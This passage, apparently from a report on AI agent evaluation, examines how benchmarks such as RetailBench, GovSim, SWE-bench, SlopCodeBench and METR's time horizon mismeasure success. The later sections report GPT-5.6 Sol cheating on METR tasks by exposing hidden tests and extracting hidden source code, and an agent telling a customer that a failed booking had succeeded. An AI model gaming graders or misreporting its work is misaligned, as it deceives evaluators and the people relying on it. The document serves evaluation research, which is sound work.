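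Rent for 180 days comes to 108,000. Before rent, GPT-5.5 made about 102,000, or 0.75 per unit sold, and DeepSeek made about 88,000, or 0.54 per unit. The oracle made 0.78 per unit. GPT-5.5 earned nearly as much per unit as the oracle but sold only half as many units, while DeepSeek earned less per unit than the oracle and also sold fewer units. An owner who sees only units sold would pick DeepSeek over GPT-5.5, even though DeepSeek was losing an average of 110 a day after rent. Its shop counted as surviving, but at that rate it would have lasted only about three more months.

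Survival time is even less informative among the shops that closed. An agent that bought nothing could have paid the rent for 50 days, and four of the seven models lasted only 58 to 73 days. MiniMax outlasted Grok by 15 days but finished 1,226 poorer. Across the ten pairs among the five failed shops, the shop that lasted longer ended richer in five and poorer in the other five. These are single runs and most of the amounts are close to zero, so the order of the failures could easily change in a second trial.

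Zhang and colleagues trace much of the loss to how the agents chose suppliers. Across all runs, agents picked the cheapest of five suppliers 55.6% of the time and the one with the best quality 21.5% of the time, close to the 20% expected from random choice. Price, the proxy the agents followed, is visible immediately, but a supplier's quality appears only later, in returned goods and customer reviews. Customers returned 8.6% of DeepSeek's sales and 6.5% of GPT-5.5's, compared with 2.0% of the oracle's.

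### Choosing runs by survival

Zhang and colleagues tried most models with several prompting methods and reported, for each model, the run in which the store stayed open longest, using final net worth and sales only to break ties. They argue that a store must stay open to achieve any other aim. They also say they chose to summarise each model by its best run because results vary so much between runs.

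The first argument is correct, but it doesn't justify a ranking. A shop that closes on day 60 can't be sound on day 180, which answers the owner's question, but a shop that stays open may or may not be sound, as DeepSeek's figures show. Survival is therefore useful as a minimum requirement, and the owner needs another measure to compare the shops that meet it.

Ranking failed shops by how long they lasted can contradict the owner's preferences. Suppose one MiniMax run had closed on day 72 with 5,000 left. The rule would still have selected the run that closed on day 73 in debt, though most owners would prefer to learn of the failure sooner and keep the money. An owner who never opened the shop would have the full 30,000, more than any of the seven models finished with.

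Reporting the best run also favours models that had more attempts, as explained earlier. This probably puts GPT-5.5 at a disadvantage, because it was too expensive to test with more than one prompting method. Zhang and colleagues state that their results describe the strongest behaviour they saw, not an average.

Unequal run lengths cause a separate problem in the last column of the table, which counts stockout days, when at least one product runs short. In RetailBench, fewer stockout days count as better. GLM-5.1 had the fewest, with 14, and GPT-5.5 had the most, with 137, but GLM-5.1's store was open for only 60 days, so it couldn't have had more than 60.

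Dividing stockout days by days open helps adjust for differences in run length. GPT-5.5 had a stockout on 76% of days, MiniMax on 71%, the oracle on 68%, DeepSeek on 64% and GLM-5.1 on 23%. GLM-5.1 still looks best because it sold an average of only four different products a day, compared with the oracle's 34, so it had fewer products to run out of. The measure also counts a day when one slow-selling item ran short the same as a day when half the shelves were empty. Comparing shops of different sizes would require something like the value of sales lost to missing stock.

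### When several agents share a resource

In GovSim (Governance of the Commons Simulation), several agents share a resource that can replenish itself, such as the fish in a lake. Each month they decide how much to take and then talk to one another. If they take too much, the resource collapses. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) lists its measures as survival rate, survival time, total gain, efficiency, equality and over-usage. Survival rate is the share of runs in which the resource lasts to the end, and survival time is the number of months it lasts.

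Early agents often failed at this. *Cooperate or Collapse* (2024), which introduced GovSim, reported a survival rate below 54% for the best model. Asking agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did extended survival by four months in a twelve-month game.

A twelve-month run may be too short to tell a stable group from one that is slowly failing. Suppose a forest starts with 1,000 trees, and the trees left after each month's cutting grow in number by 10%. The group can cut about 91 trees a month indefinitely. If it cuts 95, the forest still has 904 trees after a year, and the run counts as a survival. By the 33rd month, fewer than 95 trees are left. The four extra trees cut each month look like noise in a twelve-month run, but each one also removes the growth it would have produced.

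*Theory of Scene* (Yuan, Fang and colleagues, 2026) extended GovSim to 120 rounds. Some groups collapsed after the point where an ordinary run would have ended in success. Others used up the resource near the end of the run, which a survival count also records as a collapse. The two failures have different causes and different lessons for an owner. A group that slowly overuses a lake can't manage it, while one that keeps it stable for more than a hundred rounds and then empties it can, but gives no weight to the lake's value after measurement stops. A graph of the resource over time would distinguish these cases, but a single survival figure can't.

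It also matters whether a survival metric tracks the group or its individual members. *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) uses a version of GovSim in which individual agents can die. In one condition, groups using Qwen 3.5 122B completed all 12 rounds in every run, but an average of only 1.8 agents survived. In another condition, groups using Qwen 3.5 Flash also completed every round, and all five agents survived. Efficiency was almost the same, at 66.9% and 67.5% respectively. Some deaths may have been deliberate, since the paper studies whether agents will sacrifice themselves for the group. Even so, the number of rounds completed doesn't show that most agents in the first condition died.

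A group can also survive by catching very few fish, which preserves the stock but leaves the fishermen poor. *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Shen, Shang and colleagues, 2026) reports total gain and inequality alongside survival, then combines five measures into one score, weighted towards long survival, a high survival rate and little over-use. This weighting suits a study of sustainability, but a reader who cares more about the size of the catch needs the separate figures.

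### More measures, and the weights between them

Newer benchmarks often publish several scores. *ASIWorld* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) put 14 agents into one shared survival game for seven hours. Each agent controlled a character that had to find food, make tools, build a house and fight through dungeons. The researchers gave separate scores out of 100 for survival, combat, building and crafting, checked 24 more specific abilities, and recorded every action.

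Survival scores hardly distinguished the agents. Eight of the 14 scored between 59.6 and 60.9 on survival, but their overall scores ranged from 29.6 to 48.7. Only four got past the first dungeon floor, and five finished a house. The number of actions was no better a guide to overall performance. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash took 13,117 actions and scored 25.2 overall, while Gemini 4 Argon took 1,935 and scored 44.9, partly because it wrote programs to handle repetitive work.

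Lin and colleagues weight each part of the game in the overall score by how much content it has and how many of its steps depend on earlier ones. Claude Opus 5.5 comes first under these weights despite scoring zero for building. If the four parts counted equally, it would fall to sixth and Claude Opus 5 would come first. Weighting by content is reasonable for a game, but it has no obvious connection with what an employer wants from an agent. The comparison also comes from a single run, and Lin and colleagues say repeated runs are needed to establish how much the results vary.

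Their records also show how a progress count can affect the agent's own work. A house needs 37 pieces, and the game displays how many the agent has placed. The same page of the guide explains how to fit a door lock, which takes two units of wood and one of stone. Three agents fitted the lock, but Claude Sonnet 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra reached 37 out of 37 and moved on without it. Lin and colleagues suggest that the counter kept agents focused during the long job and made the uncounted last step easy to forget.

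*AutoVend* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives one agent 20 vending machines, a shared warehouse and 40,000 yuan (CNY) for 180 simulated days. Visiting a machine costs money, and stock expires. The main score is net assets (cash plus all unexpired stock at cost), but the paper also reports several measures of how well the agent ran the business. The figures are averages of three runs, except in the last row, which shows one run of conventional stock-control rules.

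| Agent | Net assets (thousand CNY) | Stock wasted | Profit lost to poor pricing (CNY per machine per day) | Growth per dollar of AI cost (CNY) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 309 | 0.60% | 30.18 | 1,117 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 148 | 0.27% | 2.45 | 7,023 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 134 | 1.85% | 4.22 | 31,010 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 103 | 0.16% | 1.32 | 3,235 |
| Kimi K3 | 92 | 0.60% | 3.29 | 1,920 |
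| Stock-control rules | 211 | 0.17% | 4.32 | – |

Claude Sonnet 5.5 wasted the least stock and priced it best, yet it came fourth of the five models on net assets. Its machines were completely empty on 25% of machine-days, when they had no stock to waste. The pricing measure only assesses prices for the stock an agent has, so an agent can score perfectly on it with a poor selection. GPT-6.1 Sol made by far the most money but priced worst. Its pricing loss adds up to about 109,000 CNY over 20 machines and 180 days, which can't be seen from its final net assets.

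DeepSeek is far ahead on growth per dollar, but an owner with one business who chose by that figure would end up with less money than with GPT-6.1 Sol. The table implies that a run cost about $3 with DeepSeek and $241 with GPT-6.1 Sol. The extra $238 is less than 2,000 CNY, while the additional growth was 175,000 CNY. Growth per dollar would matter to someone who could run many copies of the cheaper agent in many businesses.

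Net assets have the same weakness as net worth in Vending-Bench. By day 169 of one run, Kimi K3 had 2,158 unexpired units of a product that hadn't sold since at least day 136, and it ordered 80 more. Stock lasts at least 30 days after it reaches the warehouse, so the new units couldn't expire before day 180. They counted at full cost in the final score, even if nobody would ever buy them.

The final total can also hide a slowdown in the business. Shi and colleagues found that daily growth was lower in days 136–165 than in days 16–45 in 13 of the 15 model runs, and on average for every model. Some agents had meanwhile improved their pricing or reduced waste. DeepSeek's gross profit rose, but higher warehouse and visiting costs offset most of the increase. The comparison gives the owner a reason not to project the 180-day average over five years, but it doesn't prove that the agents became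 worse at the job, because seasons and stock levels also changed.

### The simulator's own final score

With complete records, researchers can rank the same runs by several measures, trace a loss back to the order that caused it, and let a business continue past the usual cut-off date. Zhang and colleagues designed RetailBench to run for a thousand days or more, but they evaluated the models over 180 days. If they continued the runs for five simulated years, they could see whether cash, sales or survival at six months predicted which shops lasted.

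That would test the proxy inside the simulator, whose rules also determine what counts as lasting. Zhang and colleagues describe RetailBench as a stress test, not a forecast of what a real store would earn. It has no competing shops, staff problems or suppliers that bargain strategically. If real customers punish bad service more than simulated ones do, an agent could lead at both six months and five years in the simulation and still ruin a real shop. Evidence about that has to come from outside the simulator, including from the few real shops that agents have run.

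AutoVend compares its simulated customers with real ones more thoroughly than most simulations do. Shi and colleagues built its demand model from 220,128 sales at 99 machines and tested it on eight weeks of sales that they had held back. The model reproduced total sales to within 0.7%, but its typical error for a single machine in a single week was 47% of sales. A forecast that repeated the average of the previous four weeks had a typical error of 56%.

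Those tests kept prices at their usual level. Shi and colleagues didn't check how customers respond to a price change, and they chose the price elasticities themselves, between 2.4 and 3.5 depending on the site. Elasticity is roughly the percentage by which sales fall when the price rises by 1%. In the simplest demand model, which is simpler than AutoVend's, the most profitable price is

cost × elasticity / (elasticity − 1).

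With an elasticity of 2.4, the most profitable price is 1.71 times cost. An agent that learned to charge that price would give up about 12% of the possible profit if the true elasticity were 3.5, and about 41% if it were 5.

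## Audits: what a completed task leaves out

A program written by an agent still exists after the run ends, unlike a simulated shop, so researchers can take work that a grader has marked complete and judge it again by another standard. Most of these audits concern software, where benchmarks grade automatically and experienced reviewers routinely decide whether a change is good enough to use.

### How tests decide that a task is complete

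The SWE-bench benchmarks take their tasks from open-source projects, where a user reports a problem (an issue) and a contributor proposes a code change to fix it. The project's maintainers then decide whether to merge the change into the project's code. SWE-bench Verified has 500 of these tasks from 12 projects. OpenAI selected them in 2024, after three engineers had reviewed each of 1,699 candidates.

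The agent gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) explains that the grader then runs two sets of tests, which the agent never sees. The first set fails on the old code and should pass once the issue is fixed. The second set passes on the old code and should still pass afterwards, to confirm that the change hasn't broken anything those tests cover. The task counts as complete only if every test in both sets passes.

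This can go wrong in three ways. Suppose the shop's website shows prices without tax, and the owner asks the agent to fix it.

- The grader is too lenient. Its tests check only the price of kettles, so a fix that works only for kettles passes.
- The grader is too strict. Its tests look for a function named "add_tax", which the owner never mentioned, so a correct fix with another name fails.
- The grader is right about the task, but the task is wrong about the objective. Every price is now correct, but the agent typed the tax rate into forty separate files. When the rate changes, someone will have to find all forty.

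Better tests can fix the first two faults but not the third, because the prices are correct. The owner wanted a website that would stay easy to run, but the task covered only the prices.

A score can be accurate even when the grading is poor, because wrongly accepted fixes can offset wrongly rejected ones. If an agent solves 60 tasks out of 100, and the grader rejects ten good fixes and accepts ten bad ones, the score is still 60. But anyone who trains agents on those tests will reward the ten bad fixes and penalise the ten good ones.

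### What the maintainers would merge

In March 2026, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published a study of how often maintainers would accept changes that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. Four active maintainers from three of the benchmark's twelve projects reviewed 296 changes written by five models, the newest being Claude Sonnet 4.5. The changes covered 95 of the 500 tasks, and 265 of them had passed the tests while 31 had failed.

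The maintainers weren't told whether a person or an AI had written each change. They accepted it or requested revisions, gave their main reason, and estimated how close it was to being mergeable. METR asked them to ignore whether the change included its own tests, which made the standard easier for the agents to meet.

Maintainers can disagree about good work, so METR also had them review 47 human-written changes that the projects had merged. They accepted only 68% of these. METR therefore divided each model's acceptance rate by 68%, so a model with a rate of 34% gets an adjusted score of 50%.

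On average, the models' changes passed the tests in about 56% of attempts. The maintainers would have merged about 21%, or a little over 30% after the adjustment. METR puts the average gap between the two rates at 34.9 percentage points before the adjustment and 24.2 after it. Even with the adjustment, roughly half of the changes that passed the tests weren't good enough to merge.

The adjustment is based on only 47 human-written changes, so the true acceptance rate could plausibly be anywhere from 54% to 80%. METR's confidence intervals don't include this uncertainty. The gap would be about 17 points at 54% and about 30 at 80%. Dividing by the human rate also assumes that maintainers sometimes reject good changes but never accept bad ones. If they accepted one in ten of the bad changes that passed the tests, the gap would again be close to 30 points. The size of the gap is uncertain, but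 neither problem comes close to eliminating it.

METR also tried an easier standard, which counted a change as a success if the maintainer thought it was more than 80% of the way to being mergeable. The models still scored only about half as high as they did on the tests, so maintainers' objections to final details don't explain the gap.

The reasons for rejection involve two of the three faults. Some changes passed the tests but left the issue unsolved or broke other code, so the tests were too lenient. Others worked, but their code was wordy or ignored the project's conventions. The tests correctly showed that these changes fixed the issue, but they didn't measure everything the maintainers cared about.

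The mix of problems varied by model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed many more tests than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but more of its changes that passed failed to do what the issue required. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on Claude Opus 4 mostly in code quality. GPT-5's code quality was substantially weaker than that of Anthropic's models. Two models with the same test score could therefore leave a maintainer with quite different amounts of work.

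METR doesn't claim that the agents couldn't write mergeable code. Each had one attempt, while a human contributor normally gets comments and revises, and METR thinks better prompting could fix many of the problems. The review conditions were also artificial. The maintainers couldn't run the project's usual automatic checks, the issues were old, and they may have recognised some of the human-written changes. The newest model tested dates from September 2025, so we can't tell from the study what share of a current model's passing work maintainers would accept.

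The study also found that acceptance by maintainers was improving 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than test scores. The evidence for this difference is much weaker than the evidence for the gap itself. When METR kept only the models that were the best available at their release, the difference fell to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference.

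An earlier and much smaller study, METR's 2025 *Research Update*, gives some idea of the work needed to close the gap. Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from METR's trial of how AI affects developers' speed and passed the tests 38% of the time. METR's staff reviewed 15 of its changes, including four that had passed, and judged that none could be merged as it stood. All four passing changes lacked adequate tests of their own, and three of them had poor documentation.

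The staff estimated that a person would need an average of 26 minutes to finish each passing change. The original developers had taken an average of 1.3 hours per task, so the agent had done much of the work. The staff didn't maintain the projects, and their estimates are rough guesses about four changes. Still, the agent's work was useful, though unfinished.

### Tests that reject correct work

OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores in February 2026, mainly because it had concluded that many of the tasks models still failed were faulty. The best score had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the remaining failures were due to the models or the tasks. It audited 138 tasks that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and OpenAI concluded that 59.4% of them had serious faults in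 the tests or the description.

More than a third of the audited tasks had tests that required details of one particular solution. In one, the tests import a function named "get_annotation", which the description doesn't mention, so a correct solution that uses another name fails immediately. Another 18.8% had tests for features that the description left out. One of these tasks came from a change that fixed three issues. The agent sees only one of them, but the tests cover all three.

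The 59.4% applies only to tasks that a strong model kept failing. It comes to about 82 tasks, or 16% of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those tasks without knowing the answer beforehand, the highest legitimate score would be about 84%, so a model at 80.9% could improve by only about three points.

Some models had been trained on the answers, because the projects are public and developers train models on public code. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One of them needed a parameter named "edit_only", which the task description doesn't require, and the model's reasoning referred to that parameter in a later version of the software. OpenAI also got GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash to reproduce details of the original fixes, in some cases word for word. An overly strict test therefore favours a model that has memorised the original fix over one that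 works out a different, equally good one.

OpenAI's finding seems to conflict with METR's assumption that maintainers would reject every change that failed the tests. METR checked this assumption using the 31 failing changes, which covered 27 tasks, and found only one task where the tests had rejected good work. But OpenAI deliberately looked at the tasks where such errors were most likely. A faulty test also doesn't always lead to a wrong verdict, because a change that fails an unfair test can still be too poor to merge.

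When OpenAI dropped SWE-bench Verified, it recommended a harder successor, SWE-Bench Pro, which it later audited too. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that AI agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 public tasks broken, while human engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew its recommendation.

Besides the strict tests and incomplete descriptions, the engineers in this audit found that 9.4% of the tasks had tests that covered too little, so an incomplete fix could pass. The best model's pass rate on SWE-Bench Pro had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If 30% of the tasks are broken, a model that passes 80.3% must be passing at least a third of the broken ones. Some of those passes probably come from lenient tests, and others from guessing or remembering what a strict test requires. Both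 kinds are weak evidence of how well the model can program.

### Grading what a maintainer would accept

One response is to ask maintainers, before the agent starts work, what they would accept. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, a company that sells a coding agent. Maintainers of 36 open-source projects helped write 150 tasks and spent more than 40 hours on each. For each task they listed "blockers" (faults that would stop them from merging a change) and less serious points of quality. A change with any blocker scores zero. Otherwise its score is the weighted share of the listed points that it satisfies.

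Some of the checks catch faults that ordinary tests miss. The grader runs the agent's own tests on the old code, where they should fail, since a test that passes both before and after a fix doesn't test the fix. It also limits which files the agent may change and by how much. To keep the grading from being too strict, an AI model adapts the tests to the names the agent chose, and the grader then runs them as usual. A second AI model judges readability and style. Before a task goes into the benchmark, its author tries to get a deliberately bad solution accepted and a valid alternative rejected.

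In one task, the agent must write a helper function for printing warnings and use it everywhere in the program. Claude Opus 4.8 used the helper for the first line of each long warning but printed the remaining lines directly. For now, the output is the same as if every line went through the helper. If someone later changes the helper to send warnings to a file, only the first line will go there, and the rest will still appear on the screen. The maintainer made this a blocker, so the change scores zero, even though it would pass a test of the program's output.

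Opus 4.8 had the best score at launch on the 50 hardest tasks, 13.4%, and scored 51.8% on all 150. The latter score is harder to interpret than a pass rate, because an agent that does half the tasks perfectly would score about the same as one that gets past the blockers on 70% of tasks and earns 70% of the quality points on those.

FrontierCode probably gets closer to what maintainers want than SWE-bench did, but it still only predicts their decisions. Lu and colleagues say its rate of false passes is 81% lower than SWE-Bench Pro's, but elsewhere in the same announcement they give 81% as the reduction in both kinds of error, so it isn't clear what the figure measures. Cognition keeps the tasks private, which protects them from training data but makes the grading harder to check. On its benchmark pages, Epoch AI labels SWE-bench Verified "Flawed" and a later version of FrontierCode, *FrontierCode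 1.1*, "Not enough info". A direct check would repeat METR's method by giving passing changes to maintainers who hadn't written the criteria and counting how many they merged.

### Code that the agent has to extend

Maintainers decide whether to merge a change when they review it, but they have to work with the code for years. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests part of this long-term effect by making agents build on their own earlier work. The benchmark has 36 problems divided into 196 checkpoints. At each checkpoint, the agent receives new requirements and the code it has written so far, but no record of its earlier reasoning.

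One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for a piece of text. Later checkpoints add other programming languages, searches based on the structure of the code, and automatic corrections. The requirements describe only how the program should behave, so the agent has to choose the design. An agent that builds assumptions about Python into every part of the tool will pass the first checkpoint but have to rewrite much of the tool at the second.

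Orlanski and colleagues measure the state of the code separately from whether it works. Their first measure, erosion, starts from a function's cyclomatic complexity, which is roughly one plus the number of points where the function chooses between paths. They calculate

mass of a function = complexity × √(lines of code)

erosion = mass of functions with complexity above 10 / mass of all functions.

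Suppose a program has one function with a complexity of 20 and 100 lines, and eight functions with a complexity of 5 and 25 lines each. The large function has a mass of 200 and the small ones have 25 each, so erosion is 200/400, or 0.5. The second measure, verbosity, is the share of lines that duplicate other code or match one of 137 wasteful patterns.

None of the 15 models got through a whole problem without failing a test. GPT-5.5 did best, with 14.8% of checkpoints fully correct. The figure is low partly because each checkpoint repeats the tests from earlier ones, so an early mistake can make every later checkpoint fail. Scoring the same work without the repeated tests raises GPT-5.5's result to 28.1% of checkpoints, and counting only the tests of features that the requirements explicitly describe raises it to 66.8%.

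Erosion rose in 77% of the runs and verbosity in 75.5%, which a count of completed checkpoints doesn't show. The average number of complex functions in a program grew from 3.6 at the first checkpoint to 23.7 at the last. In one problem, Claude Opus 4.7's main function grew from 38 lines to 240 because the agent kept adding nearly identical branches for each new option.

The agents' code was also worse than people's by these measures. Average erosion was 0.68, compared with 0.34 in 473 open-source Python projects, and average verbosity was 0.44, compared with 0.19. Erosion increased about five times as much per checkpoint in the agents' code as per sampled change in the human projects. The difference in averages is more convincing than the difference in rates of increase, because a checkpoint adds a whole feature, while a sampled change in a real project may be a small repair.

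Orlanski and colleagues then tried telling the agents to write better code. One set of instructions listed the kinds of wordy and overcomplicated code to avoid. The table compares this set with the ordinary instructions, which only tell the agent to solve the problem and keep track of software dependencies.

| Model | Instructions | Fully correct checkpoints | Erosion | Verbosity | Cost per checkpoint |
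|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3 Codex | Ordinary | 11.2% | 0.64 | 0.46 | $0.66 |
| GPT-5.3 Codex | With quality rules | 11.2% | 0.42 | 0.31 | $0.73 |
| GPT-5.4 | Ordinary | 10.7% | 0.51 | 0.33 | $0.72 |
| GPT-5.4 | With quality rules | 9.2% | 0.28 | 0.24 | $0.90 |
| GPT-5.5 | Ordinary | 14.8% | 0.49 | 0.32 | $1.51 |
| GPT-5.5 | With quality rules | 9.2% | 0.21 | 0.21 | $1.68 |

The quality rules cut erosion by 34% to 57%. The agents started with cleaner code, but in most cases it still got worse from checkpoint to checkpoint. Only GPT-5.4 finished with better code than it began with. A second set of instructions, which required a written plan before any code, had a similar but smaller effect.

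GPT-5.5 also got fewer checkpoints fully correct with the quality rules, 18 instead of 29. The real drop may be smaller, because the paper reports each model's best run with the ordinary instructions, and luck may have raised that run's score.

The correctness results cast some doubt on erosion as a measure. If eroded code is harder to extend, agents that halved their erosion should have done better at later checkpoints, but their overall scores show no sign of this. Perhaps problems with three to eight checkpoints are too short for poor design to cause trouble, or perhaps erosion doesn't closely track how hard code is to extend. An agent can reduce erosion to zero by splitting every large function into pieces with a complexity of 10 or less, whether or not the pieces are easier to understand. Erosion and verbosity are useful because they capture something the tests miss, but they are proxies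 too. Someone could check how good they are by measuring how long people or agents take to make later changes to the same code.

### AI judges and fluent failures

Many tasks have no test suite. A program can't easily check whether a customer got good advice, and testing a refund in a live shop may require paying one. For these tasks, developers often have an AI model read the record of the agent's work and decide whether the agent succeeded.

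*Inducing Reward-Free Judging Rubrics that Reduce Over-Crediting in Agent Evaluation* tested this with simulated customer-service tasks whose true results the researchers could look up in a database. They compared a judge that followed general written instructions with one whose instructions had been revised by a separate process, using runs that the judge had marked wrongly. The first judge passed nine of 52 failed runs, and the second passed six.

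The paper describes this as over-crediting about half as often, but six is only a third fewer than nine. The judges disagreed on only three runs, and even if both sets of instructions were equally lenient, all three disagreements would go the same way one time in four. On a set of simulated shopping tasks, the numbers of false passes were almost equal, at 23 and 22 out of 47 failures.

The three runs still show how a judge goes wrong. The judge with general instructions passed all three with high confidence. In one, the booking system returned an error because the payment didn't add up, but the agent told the customer that the booking had succeeded. In another, the agent explained how much the customer would save by downgrading some flights but never made the change. In the third, it promised a certificate without verifying the order.

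The false-pass rate of 17% also makes this judge look better than it was. Only ten of the 62 test runs had succeeded, and the judge recognised two of them. It also passed nine of the 52 failed runs, so nine of its 11 passes were wrong. With the revised instructions, six of its eight passes were wrong. A program that marked every run as a failure would have been right 84% of the time, more often than either version of the judge. When most attempts fail, as they do on hard tasks, even a fairly low false-pass rate can mean that most of the runs a judge passes are failures.

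The same small model (7 billion parameters) served as both agent and judge. A stronger judge should be able to notice an explicit error message, so the exact rates don't apply to current systems. The paper's advice to worry more about false passes than false failures also needs care on long tasks, because it assumes that a false failure leads only to a quick retry. That is true of a five-minute conversation, but if the judge wrongly rejects a month's work, the retry takes another month.

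### One agent, three time horizons

The 50% time horizon puts many completed tasks into a single number, so it takes on the faults of whatever decides that each task is complete. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR estimates it. For most tasks, METR pays skilled professionals to attempt the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. The agent then attempts each task six times. Software and human reviewers look for cheating, and METR fits a curve that relates the agent's chance of success to the human time. The curve has the form

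chance of success = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is 50%. With a horizon of two hours and β = 1, the agent has an 80% chance of completing a half-hour task and a 20% chance of completing an eight-hour one.

The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long an agent can work unattended. It also averages over tasks that vary widely. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

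METR says its tasks are unlike most jobs. They come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, they are self-contained, and a program can usually grade them. The human times come from people who were new to the work, as a freelancer would be. Even if the grader made no mistakes, a horizon of 11 hours wouldn't mean that the agent can do 11 hours of an experienced employee's work. The shop's owner has the same problem here as with the tax rate, because the grader scores the task correctly but the task doesn't measure what the owner wants to know.

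As agents improved, METR began to run out of tasks that were difficult enough to test them. It enlarged the set from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026, but by February it described even this set as nearly saturated. When an agent passes almost everything, the point where the curve crosses 50% depends on a handful of long tasks. In March 2026, METR reported that correcting a mistake in how it fitted the curve had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%, with less effect on older models. Since May, METR's page has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable.

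The shape of the curve can matter even for shorter horizons. *How to game the METR plot*, a critical forum post, points out that Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded on about 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet had an estimated horizon of 59 minutes. Its failures on every task lasting two to four hours lowered the whole curve.

OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol combined this shortage of long tasks with frequent cheating. METR detected a higher rate of cheating than in any public model it had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task, the model hid code in its intermediate submissions that revealed the hidden tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR calculated the horizon in three ways:

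| How METR counted cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure (its usual method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

The same runs can produce very different horizons depending on how the evaluator counts cheating. Suppose an agent makes ten attempts at tasks that take people 20 hours. It succeeds honestly in three, fails honestly in three and cheats in four. Its success rate is 30% if cheating counts as failure, 50% if the evaluator discards the four cheating runs, and 70% if cheating counts as success. With β = 1 and no other data, the horizons are about 9, 20 and 47 hours. If success falls more slowly with task length, so that β is 0.5, they are about 4, 20 and 109 hours.

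METR didn't consider any of its three figures a robust measure of what GPT-5.6 Sol could do. The first depends on detecting the cheating and deciding what counts as cheating. The second leaves no data for several of the long tasks that most affect the estimate. The third is far beyond the range in which METR trusts its tasks. METR instead relied on other benchmark scores from OpenAI and on the long-term trend, and concluded that the model was not significantly ahead of the best existing ones.

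The three methods also measure different things. Counting cheating as failure shows how often the agent delivers honest, finished work under these instructions, which is closest to what the shop's owner needs. Any cheating that METR missed still counts as success, so the figure may be too high for that purpose. It may also be too low as a measure of ability, because an agent that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. So an evaluator who wants to know whether a model could be dangerous can't assume that it is unable to do the tasks it cheated on.

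Discarding the cheating runs works only if the agent cheats equally often on tasks it could and couldn't solve. In the planted-shortcut experiments, agents cheated more on harder tasks. If GPT-5.6 Sol did the same, discarding its cheating runs removed mostly runs that would have failed, which made the measured horizon too long. Counting cheating as success measures how well the agent can satisfy the grader by any means, which is a real ability but gives little reason to trust the agent to run a shop.

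### How METR has assessed later models

METR also ran into the limits of its tasks in June 2026, when it tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks. The model solved some that no public model had solved in METR's earlier tests, and METR couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities. On a more open-ended research task, METR saw it make poor choices about which proxies for success to focus on.

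To assess Mythos 5.1 in September, METR relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee, and ran a few tests of its own. It found Mythos 5.2 substantially better than Fable 5.1 at tasks with checkable answers. The evidence for this was mostly one task about training a small language model quickly and information from Anthropic. METR did not base either summary on a time horizon, which avoids relying on an unreliable number but makes its conclusions depend more on Anthropic. Anthropic could also review and edit the text before METR approved the final version.

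METR published an update on the time horizon on 20 November 2026, using a larger set of tasks. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled the update *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and added in the title that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The new tasks include some that METR estimates would take people far longer than the old ones, and some that are more open-ended, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of a report in MIT Technology Review.

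The models did worse on tasks that needed judgement than on coding. When they designed new AI evaluations, METR's researchers didn't consider any of them useful. The models also scored philosophical arguments less well than people did. The researchers are the people who would use the evaluations, so their opinion is much closer to what METR wants to know than a passed test would be. But getting that opinion takes up the time of a few experts, and a different group might have found some of the evaluations useful.

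## Observation: what happens in real use

People who use agents for their own work ought to be good judges of whether an agent helps, because they care about the result and live with it after any test would have ended. METR checked this in early 2025 by comparing the time developers thought AI saved them with the time their work actually took.

### Developers who thought they were faster

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) studied 16 developers who had worked on their open-source projects for an average of five years. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether the developer could use AI for that task. When AI was allowed, most developers worked in Cursor, a code editor, with Claude 3.5 or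 3.7 Sonnet. The 16 developers finished 246 tasks, which took two hours on average, and reported their own times, including any revisions after review.

Tasks took 19% longer with AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to reduce the time by 24%, and after the study they still estimated a 20% reduction. Economics experts had forecast a 39% reduction on average, and machine learning experts 38%.

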